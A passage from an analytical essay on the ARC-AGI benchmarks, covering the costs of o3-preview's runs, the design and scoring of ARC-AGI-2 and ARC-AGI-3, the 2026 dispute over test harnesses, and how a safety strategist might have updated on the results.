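ARC Prize's December 2024 report also still lists one of the March prices. Its other costs now use $80 per million tokens, but the low-compute run on the public puzzles is still listed at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle. At $80 per million tokens, the total should be about $8,880, or $22 per puzzle. The uncorrected row makes the high-compute run on the public puzzles appear to cost only 11 times as much as the low-compute run, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

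### The price of the last dozen puzzles

Each additional puzzle solved with high compute cost far more than the average puzzle. At o3-pro's price, the low-compute run cost about $35 for each semi-private puzzle it solved. The high-compute run cost about $453,000 more and solved 11.8 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. On the public set, with the low-compute total corrected, the high-compute run cost about $751,000 more and solved 35 more puzzles, or $21,500 for each additional one.

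These figures cover the whole range from 6 to 1,024 samples, and the first few additional puzzles were probably much cheaper than the last. Suppose each doubling of the samples added 1.6 points, the average over that range. Going from 6 samples to 12 would have cost another $2,680, or about $1,700 for each extra puzzle solved. Going from 512 to 1,024 would have cost $228,000, or about $143,000 for each extra puzzle. A developer who stopped early could have gotten some of the improvement for a small fraction of the money.

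All of these amounts are proportional to the token price, so the ratio between the two runs depends only on the number of tokens. Each additional semi-private puzzle cost about $29,000 at o1's price and about $288,000 at o1-pro's.

### What people cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize said it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025), which announced ARC-AGI-2 the following March, gave a figure of $17. The higher figure came from tests with more than 400 people, who received $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize paid them for turning up to attract enough people, since only 70% of those who registered came. It thought people could do the work for $2 to $5 a puzzle, but reported $17 because that was what it had spent.

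| Estimate for o3-preview | Compared with $5 per puzzle | Compared with $17 per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute, $20 | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| Low compute, $201 | 40 times | 12 times |
| Low compute, $27 | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| High compute, $4,560 | 912 times | 268 times |

The low-compute run therefore cost either about as much as human labour or far more, depending on two choices unrelated to the model's ability. The high-compute run cost far more than human labour under any assumption.

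A wage is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to replace a person with a model. It is less useful for comparing how efficiently the two think, because most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, as ARC Prize pointed out in 2026. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.6 cents of electricity. A model's retail price covers hardware and staff as well as energy, so comparing it with the cost of the brain's electricity errs in the other direction and makes the model look too inefficient.

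Ord compared the amount of thinking instead. His ten-year-old child could solve one of these puzzles in about four minutes. Ord calculated that the high-compute run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced about 137 pages of text per attempt. That comes to about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as the 44 million in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The word count is converted from tokens at the usual rate for English prose, but much of o3-preview's text may have been rows of digits. Ord's comparison also applies only to the high-compute run. By the same arithmetic, the low-compute run scored 75.7% and produced about 820 pages per puzzle, which is still a lot for a small coloured grid but less than 1% of the high-compute amount.

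### Cost as part of the score

ARC Prize responded to o3-preview by making cost a required part of its results. Chollet and colleagues gave the reasoning in their report on the 2024 competition. They argued that a method which searches for answers can always score higher with more computing. Each score for such a method therefore applies only to a given budget.

By one estimate, reaching 85% with Greenblatt's approach of having a language model write large numbers of programs would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. o3-preview's high-compute run scored 87.5%, and at o1's or o3-pro's price it cost a fraction of that amount. At o1-pro's price, the run cost $3.42 million, about the same as the estimate for writing programs in bulk with a much older model.

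The low-compute run does better in this comparison. Greenblatt had estimated that a score of 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle, one fiftieth of the number needed for 85%. If costs rise in proportion to the number of programs, 100 puzzles would cost at least $40,000. o3-preview scored higher for $2,680, or for $20,100 even at o1-pro's price. More attempts with an old method could not have produced that result so cheaply.

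A specialised program was cheaper still. ARC Prize listed the winner of the 2024 competition at 53.5% for 25 cents a puzzle, though that score was on the private set. Its developers built it only for ARC puzzles, while o3-preview could also write software and answer science questions.

In March 2025, ARC Prize said that all its reporting would include a measure of efficiency, and its new leaderboard plotted score against cost. It measured efficiency in money because the work of both people and models can be priced. By mid-2025 it was arguing that every benchmark should do the same, because a developer can buy extra accuracy: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." The current policy uses public retail prices rather than a company's internal costs. Outsiders can check retail prices, but these also change with competition and discounts.

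The same mid-2025 results show that price alone does not measure ability either. o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle. The released o3 at high effort, which ARC Prize had been unable to test properly in April, scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle.

### Whether a high price was a reason to discount the score

Ord had argued soon after the announcement that o3's extreme costs made it less impressive than it first appeared. On this view, OpenAI had shown what a very large budget could buy, but nobody could yet use the ability for anything. Each further improvement also required several times as much computing as the one before. If using more computing was the only way to raise a score, the price could fall only as fast as computing became cheaper.

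Chollet agreed that o3 was uneconomic at the time, but he expected cost-performance to improve "quite dramatically over the next few months and years". Greenblatt had also treated expensive results as an early warning that cheap ones would follow. Once engineers know that something is possible, they can train a later model to do it in fewer steps, without waiting for cheaper chips.

Many people gave Ord a version of this reply. When he checked in April 2025, he found that the price had increased tenfold. The increase came from a change in ARC Prize's assumption about a test that had finished four months earlier, not from a rise in OpenAI's costs or prices, so it could not show whether such abilities were becoming cheaper.

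The revision also changed Ord's view of how much o3 had improved on o1. In December, o3-preview had appeared well above the trend of the o1 models on the chart Ord was looking at. The new price, about ten times the old one, left it "barely above" the trend, and Ord thought training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. He became less impressed by the step from o1 to o3 and more impressed by o3-mini, a small model that used about a thousandth of the computing.

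That conclusion weakened when ARC Prize cut the estimate to $27, which moved o3-preview almost back to its original position on the chart. The conclusion was doubtful even at $200, because ARC Prize put o1-pro's score at about 50% for the same estimated cost, some 25 points below o3-preview. Price does not explain that gap, though the training on ARC puzzles might account for part of it.

For the first six months, the sceptics had the stronger argument about usefulness. No other system in ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison reached 75.7% at any price, and the released o3 scored well below that. But the released o3 still scored higher than o1-pro at one four-hundredth of o1-pro's estimated cost, so scores in the fifties had already become cheap.

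| System | Date of result | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3-preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | mid-2025 | 33.3% | $0.04 |
| Released o3, high effort | mid-2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

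A year after the o3 announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. In an announcement that Willison quoted, ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency. That figure assumes a price of $80 per million tokens for o3, which ARC Prize had adopted the day before. The improvement would have been about 290-fold at o1's price and about 2,900-fold at o1-pro's.

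The estimated price drop depends even more on which o3-preview run is the starting point. The high-compute run was unusually inefficient because it cost 170 times as much as the low-compute run for 12 more points. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.3 times cheaper than the low-compute run, though it also scored about 15 points higher. The 390-fold figure describes the falling price of a score near 90% and does not apply to o3-preview's abilities in general.

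Most of that fall probably came from using fewer tokens. At $80 per million tokens, $11.64 buys about 145,000, compared with the 57 million that o3-preview used on each puzzle at high compute. OpenAI would have had to cut its price per token several hundredfold to save as much without reducing the number of tokens. The expensive search had improved one model's results, and a later model no longer required it.

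The price had fallen much further by 31 July 2026, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 scored 89.0% for two cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. All 100 puzzles cost about $2, compared with $456,000 for o3-preview's high-compute run. The two scores differ by 1.5 points, which is well within chance, so the cost of this level of performance fell by a factor of about 230,000 in 19 months. V4 Flash also scored 13 points higher than o3-preview's low-compute run, at about 1/1,300 of the cost. DeepSeek's earlier model R1 had scored 15.8% for six cents per puzzle.

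Cheaper tokens must account for part of this second fall, because at $80 per million, two cents buys only 250 tokens, too few to write out a large answer grid. DeepSeek's model was also about 250 times cheaper than a person at $5 per puzzle, and anyone could download it. A person may still be cheaper if only electricity is counted, since the energy a brain uses in four minutes would cost less than a thirtieth of a cent.

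Chollet and Greenblatt were therefore right that costs would fall and, if anything, too cautious about how fast. After one year, GPT-5.2 Pro's cost per puzzle was within ARC Prize's range for humans, and seven months later DeepSeek's model was far below that range. Ord was right that o3-preview was impractical, but the high cost lasted only a short time compared with the years a regulator or research programme usually needs to prepare.

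Some of the saving may be specific to ARC, because a model trained on similar puzzles can solve them in fewer steps. Leaked ARC-AGI-1 answers can't be the whole explanation, because the same DeepSeek model scored 61.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for four cents a puzzle. But ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured grid, so that result doesn't show that the cost of solving other kinds of unfamiliar problems fell as quickly.

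## The harder successor tests, March 2025 to December 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3. The new test kept the coloured grids and the two attempts per puzzle, but every AI system ARC Prize tried scored close to zero. Thirteen months later, the best model scored 85%. By then ARC Prize had also released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test.

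### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 had several known faults by the end of 2024. Brute-force programs had together solved about half of its private puzzles, and the public puzzles were easier than the private ones. *ARC-AGI-2* adds that the organisers had used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and had given contestants roughly 10,000 scores on them. Contestants learn a little about the private puzzles when a change to their program raises its score, and over thousands of scores they can learn a lot.

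For the new evaluation sets, ARC Prize removed every puzzle that anyone had solved in the 2020 competition. It also studied where reasoning models went wrong and wrote new puzzles to target those weaknesses. In one puzzle, rectangles with holes in them act as a key, showing what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. Models looked for symmetries and reflections but did not work out that the rectangles stood for something. Another puzzle requires the solver to combine several rules by cropping the grid to a frame, resizing the coloured objects and fitting each one into the hole that matches its shape. In a third, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. Some puzzles also have to be solved in order, because each object's position depends on where the previous one went.

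ARC Prize tested the candidate puzzles on 407 people in 90-minute sessions, and they solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. Their occupations and experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles made no clear difference to their results. A puzzle could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize then created three sets of 120 puzzles each (public, semi-private and private), with average human success rates within one percentage point of each other.

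The organisers reported that their human panel scored 100%. That result follows from their decision to drop any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. Between two and ten people tried each one. If ten people try a puzzle that only 30% of the population can solve, there is an 85% chance that at least two will succeed and the puzzle will be kept. The 100% therefore means that some people could solve each puzzle, not that any one person could solve them all. The average participant scored 60%.

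ARC Prize said that the new test was still about as easy for people as the old one, but people found it a good deal harder, judging by how long they took. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* gives a lower average of 2.7 minutes for the newer puzzles, which is still more than five times as long as for the older ones. The average scores of 64.2% and 60% seem to support ARC Prize's claim, but the first comes from online participants and the second from people paid to attend in person.

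### The scores at launch

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel, at least two people per puzzle | 98% | 100% |
| Human average | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | perhaps 15–20% (estimate) |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| 2024 competition winner | 53.5% | 3% |
| o1-pro | about 50% | about 1% (estimate) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0% |
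| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% |
| Released o3, medium effort (April 2025) | 53% | 2.9% |

ARC Prize based both estimates on o3-preview's existing answers to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles carried over into ARC-AGI-2, and did not run the model on the finished test. The estimates may be too high, because only the newly written puzzles were designed to challenge reasoning models. ARC Prize said reaching 15 to 20% would cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

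The lowest scores in the table are weak evidence of which system was better. On 120 puzzles, 4% is about five correct answers and 2.9% is three or four. *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise, and its May 2025 list gives o3-mini 3%, up from zero at launch. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort, the model answered only 15 of the 120 puzzles and got about one right.

Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The estimate of 15 to 20% is consistent with his prediction for o3. The launch figures don't settle his prediction for people, because the 60% describes an average participant and the 100% describes a group. With high compute, the gap between o3-preview and an average participant was perhaps 40 to 45 points, smaller than the 65 or more that Chollet's numbers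 might have led a reader to expect.

### Why a new test starts with low scores

Building a new test from puzzles that current models fail exaggerates both the initial fall in scores and the later recovery. Suppose a model solves 750 of 1,000 puzzles that people can solve. On a new test made from the other 250, its score falls from 75% to about zero, although its ability has not changed. If a later model solves 900 of the 1,000, including all of the original 750, it solves 150 of the 250 puzzles on the new test and scores 60%. On the full collection, the improvement is from 75% to 90%.

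ARC Prize selected its puzzles less mechanically. It wrote many of them after studying how models failed, and it removed old ones because simple programs had solved them. These choices also lowered models' scores, and they explain much of the drop from 75.7% to about 4%.

The average participant solved 60% of these puzzles, so they were not impossible, and the drop also reflects a real weakness in the models. In early 2025, many people could solve puzzles that reasoning models almost never could. The scores could not show how long this would last, because that depended on whether the failures had one cause or many and on how much effort companies would put into fixing them.

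ARC Prize thought progress would require new ideas and titled one of its launch charts "Scale is Not Enough". There was also reason to expect quick progress, because a computer can check a proposed rule against a puzzle's examples, and developers had already used such automatic checking to train models in mathematics and programming.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3 did well on the original test, but work on the harder test had begun years earlier. On the day of the o3 announcement, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, and the paper *ARC-AGI-2* puts the start in late 2021. ARC Prize also mentioned that day that work had begun on a third test in a completely different format. These dates rule out the simplest version of the charge that the designers moved the goalposts, which is that they thought of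 the new tests in response to o3's score.

But the designers can't have designed all of ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, because some of the new puzzles target weaknesses that ARC Prize found in reasoning models, and the first public reasoning model appeared in September 2024. Testing with human participants began that November. Although the plan predated these models, the designers openly said that they fitted the final selection of puzzles to the newest systems.

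The competition rules are a stronger example of a moved target. In December 2024, ARC Prize promised to keep offering its grand prize until an efficient, open-source program scored 85%. When the 2025 competition opened, the threshold was still 85%, but the puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2 and were much harder. A team that had improved from 55% to 85% on the old puzzles over the winter would have won nothing. ARC Prize had announced the change in advance, and it had good reason to retire the old private puzzles, because thousands of scores had leaked information about them.

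The designers' broader answer is that the series is supposed to change. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the goal as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". On this view, each test shows what remains to be done, and is no longer useful once developers have done it. This is a sensible way to direct research, and it is consistent with Chollet's statement, made before the o3 result, that a system that passed would probably not be AGI.

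If designers release a test only when they have found something that models do badly, every launch will show a gap, whether AI is progressing slowly or quickly. A low score on a new test is therefore limited evidence about the pace of progress. The time developers take to close each gap is more informative.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 4% to 91%

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
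| March 2025 | o3-preview, low compute | about 4% (estimate) | $200 (later revised to $27) |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | 2025 competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's method | 54% | about $30 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
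| December 2026 | 2026 competition winner | 91.25% | not reported |

By the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led the ordinary commercial models with 37.6%. Poetiq did better by adding a "refinement loop" to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In such a loop, a model proposes solutions, the system checks them against the puzzle's examples, and failures go back for correction until one fits. This raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. The method exploits a solver's ability to test its guesses before submitting an answer, the feature of ARC that Pfister and Jud had criticized.

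ARC Prize concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score, but still thought that matching human efficiency would require new scientific ideas. High scores soon followed. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 84.6%, which ARC Prize had verified. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) presented GPT-5.5 as a model for coding, research and other computer work. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that it scored 85.0% at about one seventh of Deep Think's cost. The 0.4-point difference is less than one puzzle, so the two results differ meaningfully only in cost.

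These were large models running on their owners' computers. On 4 December 2026, the organisers announced that competition entries had also passed 85% without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams did so on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Nobody had won the original prize before the organisers replaced ARC-AGI-1, so the award went to a program for the replacement test.

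Part of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspected when Gemini 3 used ARC's colour codes. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could give a model this practice without seeing any private puzzle. The model writes and solves new puzzles in the ARC style, a computer checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough for most test puzzles to resemble something the model has practised.

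ARC Prize had made such practice more useful by closely matching its public and private sets. It did this so that scores on the different sets would be comparable, which they had not been on ARC-AGI-1.

Results from very small networks also raise doubts about how much general ability the test requires. One 2026 entry used a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, close to what Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, had scored a year earlier. A narrow program can therefore do moderately well on ARC-AGI-2, as narrow programs had on ARC-AGI-1. The commercial models' scores are still more impressive because those models can do many other things, but the score alone doesn't show whether a system has that broader ability.

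### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third test on 25 March 2026 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the goal and use what they learn on one level to get through the next, harder one. The game changes only when the player acts, so there is no time pressure.

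ARC Prize set up a studio and wrote its own game engine to build the games. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. Because of what happened to ARC-AGI-2, it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It also compared games by writing programs to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

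The scoring measures how quickly a player learns. For each level, the score is based on

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. At 50 actions it gets 4%, and ARC Prize ends the attempt there. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes the first two of five levels as efficiently as a person gets only 20% for the game.

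Both halves of the launch slogan therefore need qualification. A model could finish every level and still score 11% if it used three times as many actions as people did. The human score of 100% has the same basis as on ARC-AGI-2. Ten people tested each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the published game records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

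The gap at launch was still very large. *ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. These models failed to get past the early levels, so the strict formula cannot explain most of the gap.

### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize tested all models with the same short instruction and almost no harness, the software that decides what a model sees, remembers and may do. It worried that scores achieved with a clever harness would reflect the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses after studying three of the public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1%. On another, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

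The trial showed that models could read the grids and send moves well enough to win some games. It also showed that help designed for particular games might be useless in others. ARC Prize therefore put results from specialised harnesses on a separate leaderboard and warned readers not to take them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness was distorting the results. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%, although it could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's staff found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

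OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material that would otherwise be lost. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI gave the model no extra information about the games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored. The comparison probably favours OpenAI, because its 38.3% came from the easier public games, while official scores come from the hidden ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% as much on the hidden games as on the public ones. If that ratio held with the new settings, it would score about 22% on the hidden games, below Opus 5.

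In a reply that The Decoder quoted, Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's point. He still ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that any customer could use, even if they differed between companies, provided ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. This distinction is reasonable because human testers remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and letting a model do the same gives it no hints about the games.

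ARC Prize used both arrangements when it tested GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its standard harness left the model to decide what to write in the notes that it carried forward. The "Provider Adapter" kept OpenAI's hidden reasoning and used compaction. The results on the 55 semi-private games, by reasoning effort, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
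| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as at low effort. ARC Prize did not explain the difference. Perhaps without private reasoning Astra did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. That would fit OpenAI's complaint, because the lower score would come from losing the model's thoughts rather than from too little thinking.

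Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticized the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase between models released in the same year. Constantin goes too far in crediting the harness with the score, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games, when OpenAI gave it much the same advantages in July. Astra needed both its own ability and a working memory to reach 99.9%.

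With the adapter, Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win, and acknowledged that it had been wrong about the leading models. Astra remained expensive, however. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

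By December, the leading models had improved further, though the gap between the harnesses remained. Faisal gives the following scores from that month's results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Google's model scores far below the other two with the standard harness but nearly completes the test with Google's own settings. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source programs with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

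### ARC-AGI-4 and Chollet's criterion for AGI

Developers took about five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, thirteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and, if the Provider Adapter counts, just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. These periods are an imperfect measure of progress because the tests differ and companies paid little attention to the first one for years. By late 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models. More attention would have shortened the later periods even if AI had been improving at a constant rate.

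The shorter lifetimes do not meet Chollet's criterion, that AGI arrives when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. But they make the criterion less useful as a warning, because it remains unmet whether AI takes five years or five months to master the next such task. ARC Prize's version, in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, is weaker still, because it refers to tasks that "we can find", and a small group of designers might run out of ideas before AI matched people at everything.

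The words "easy" and "hard" were also less definite than they sounded. The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and perhaps 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so many of these tasks were not easy for everyone. Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the hidden games than the average person did on the public ones. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 had therefore closed by September 2026 if AI is compared with an average person, but it was still open in December if AI must get a perfect score with the standard harness.

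ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it had said at launch a perfect score would not prove AGI. That is consistent, but *ARC-AGI-3* also says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. The leaderboard can hardly do that if it shows 99.9% for a system that ARC Prize doesn't consider AGI.

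The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

These subjects may move the series away from Chollet's criterion. The first three tests used tasks that at least some members of the public could do without training. Few people can improve an AI system or produce an important new idea on request, and the December results post cited Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. ARC-AGI-4 could still fit the criterion if it asks for small inventions that ordinary people make easily, such as a new game for children. But if most people would also fail the test, a low AI score would show that invention is hard,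 not that people have a general ability that AI lacks.

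## What a strategist should have updated on at the time

In January 2025, someone setting priorities for AI safety work had o3-preview's two scores, the note about its ARC training, rough costs of $20 and $3,400 per puzzle, and the other scores that OpenAI announced on the same day. They had no results yet from ARC-AGI-2 or the released o3. One score can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so whether these results were a milestone, the subject of much of the public argument, was too vague a question to guide a decision.

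### Six claims in place of one

People who called the result a milestone could have meant any of these:

- Reasoning models can solve puzzles of an unfamiliar kind, by working out rules they have not practised.
- More test-time compute buys more ability.
- This ability will soon be cheap.
- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is nearer than people had thought.
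- o3 is close to general human ability.
- Safety priorities should change now.

The claim about priorities depends on the benefits and drawbacks of particular plans, so the score has no likelihood ratio for it. The table gives illustrative figures for the other five claims. These figures are judgments, and readers can replace them with their own. The claim about transformative AI needs a date, so the table uses the end of 2030.

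| Claim | Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can solve unfamiliar puzzles | a score of at least 75% by the end of 2024 | 36% | 2% | 18 |
| More test-time compute buys more ability | 1,024 samples beat six by 9 to 12 points | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| The ability will soon be cheap | at least 75%, at about $20 a puzzle | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Transformative AI arrives by 2030 | at least 75% by the end of 2024 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
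| o3 is close to general human ability | at least 75% by the end of 2024 | 95% | 21% | 4.5 |

### Two worked updates

OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 32%, so a strategist might have started at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, on the claim about unfamiliar puzzles. Even if the claim was true, a score of 75% by December was far from certain, because a model might find the rules and then lose track of positions in large grids. If the claim was false, the score would have to come from something else, such as leaked answers or practice puzzles that happened to cover most of the hidden ones. Neither was likely, because the practice puzzles were separate from the hidden ones and heavy practice alone had barely raised the scores of frozen networks.

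1.5 × (36% ÷ 2%) = 27, or a probability of 96%

Suppose the strategist started with a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, of transformative AI by 2030. A high ARC score was somewhat more likely if such AI was close. But it could easily happen even if transformative AI takes until 2045, because a model can be good at inferring rules from examples and still be unable to run a long project. Greenblatt had thought it quite possible that existing methods could pass ARC.

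1/3 × (30% ÷ 20%) = 0.5, or a probability of 33%

If the strategist's forecast rises by about five percentage points a year around 2030, this shift brings it forward by about 20 months. The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold each moved by about a year.

The contrast comes from how likely the score was if each claim was false, not from the different starting points. If the strategist had also started at 25% on unfamiliar puzzles, the score would have raised that to 86%. A likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Anyone who gave the score a 20% chance without transformative AI by 2030 therefore could not multiply their odds by more than five, however sure they were that an advanced system would pass.

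The two calculations must also give the score the same overall probability before the announcement, and both imply about 22%. A strategist who treats the score as extremely unlikely in one calculation and as routine in the other has made a mistake.

One clear success can settle whether something is possible, and later successes add little. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *o3* gave an example involving ten private logic puzzles. The commenter had expected language models to remain bad at long chains of reasoning, and o1 solved only one puzzle. When DeepSeek's reasoning model solved two and explained them well, the commenter abandoned that hypothesis, writing that it "can only be falsified once". A score of five or eight out of ten would not prompt another change of that size. The commenter still doubted that models could invent new concepts or reason well where the steps are hard to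 check, and thought AGI would need both.

### How practice and price affect each claim

Training on the public puzzles matters most for the claim that o3 was close to general human ability. A person can solve ARC puzzles without 300 practice puzzles, and a system with general human ability should be able to do the same. Practice would add little to such a system's chance of a high score, but it could help a narrower system a lot. If it raised the narrower system's chance from 10% to 21%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9.5 to 4.5. A strategist who gave the claim a 2% probability before seeing the score should then raise it to 8% instead of 16%.

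Even the 8% estimate doesn't account for the public puzzles that o3-preview missed, many of which were easy for people. If a system with general human ability had a 20% chance of failing like this and a narrower system had a 90% chance, these failures lower the probability back to 2%.

High cost weakens the same claim, because a large budget can raise a narrower system's score. This objection applies mainly to the 87.5% score, the one above the 85% pass mark, and less to the 75.7% run, which cost about $20 per puzzle.

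Neither the practice on ARC nor the price much weakens the claim about test-time compute. Both runs used the same model with the same ARC practice, so practice alone can't explain why 1,024 samples did better than six. The comparison was meant to show the effect of spending more, so the price is not a rival explanation either. Practice could still have made the extra samples more useful on ARC than they would be on other tasks, which limits how widely the finding applies. The claim about unfamiliar puzzles also remains likely. If the training doubled the chance of a misleading score from 1% to 2%, it lowered the probability of that claim only from 98% to 96%.

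The score was weak evidence about whether the ability would become cheap. The existing price trend, which Ryan Kidd put at a tenfold fall each year in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, was better evidence. At that rate, a price of $20 per puzzle would fall in about seven months to $5, which is what ARC Prize could pay a person to solve one. A price of $3,400 would take almost three years to fall that far.

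Commenters in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether o3's cost would follow the trend. One expected it to fall by orders of magnitude within months, because OpenAI had shown o3 before making it efficient, whereas companies usually announce a model when it is nearly ready to sell. If the cost could not fall that far, the commenter would consider that strong evidence against the whole approach. Another replied that nobody had made GPT-4 or AlphaZero a thousand times cheaper within five months of its announcement. That was a good reason to doubt the fastest predictions, but a tenfold annual fall is a much weaker claim.

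### Why the day's five scores were not five pieces of evidence

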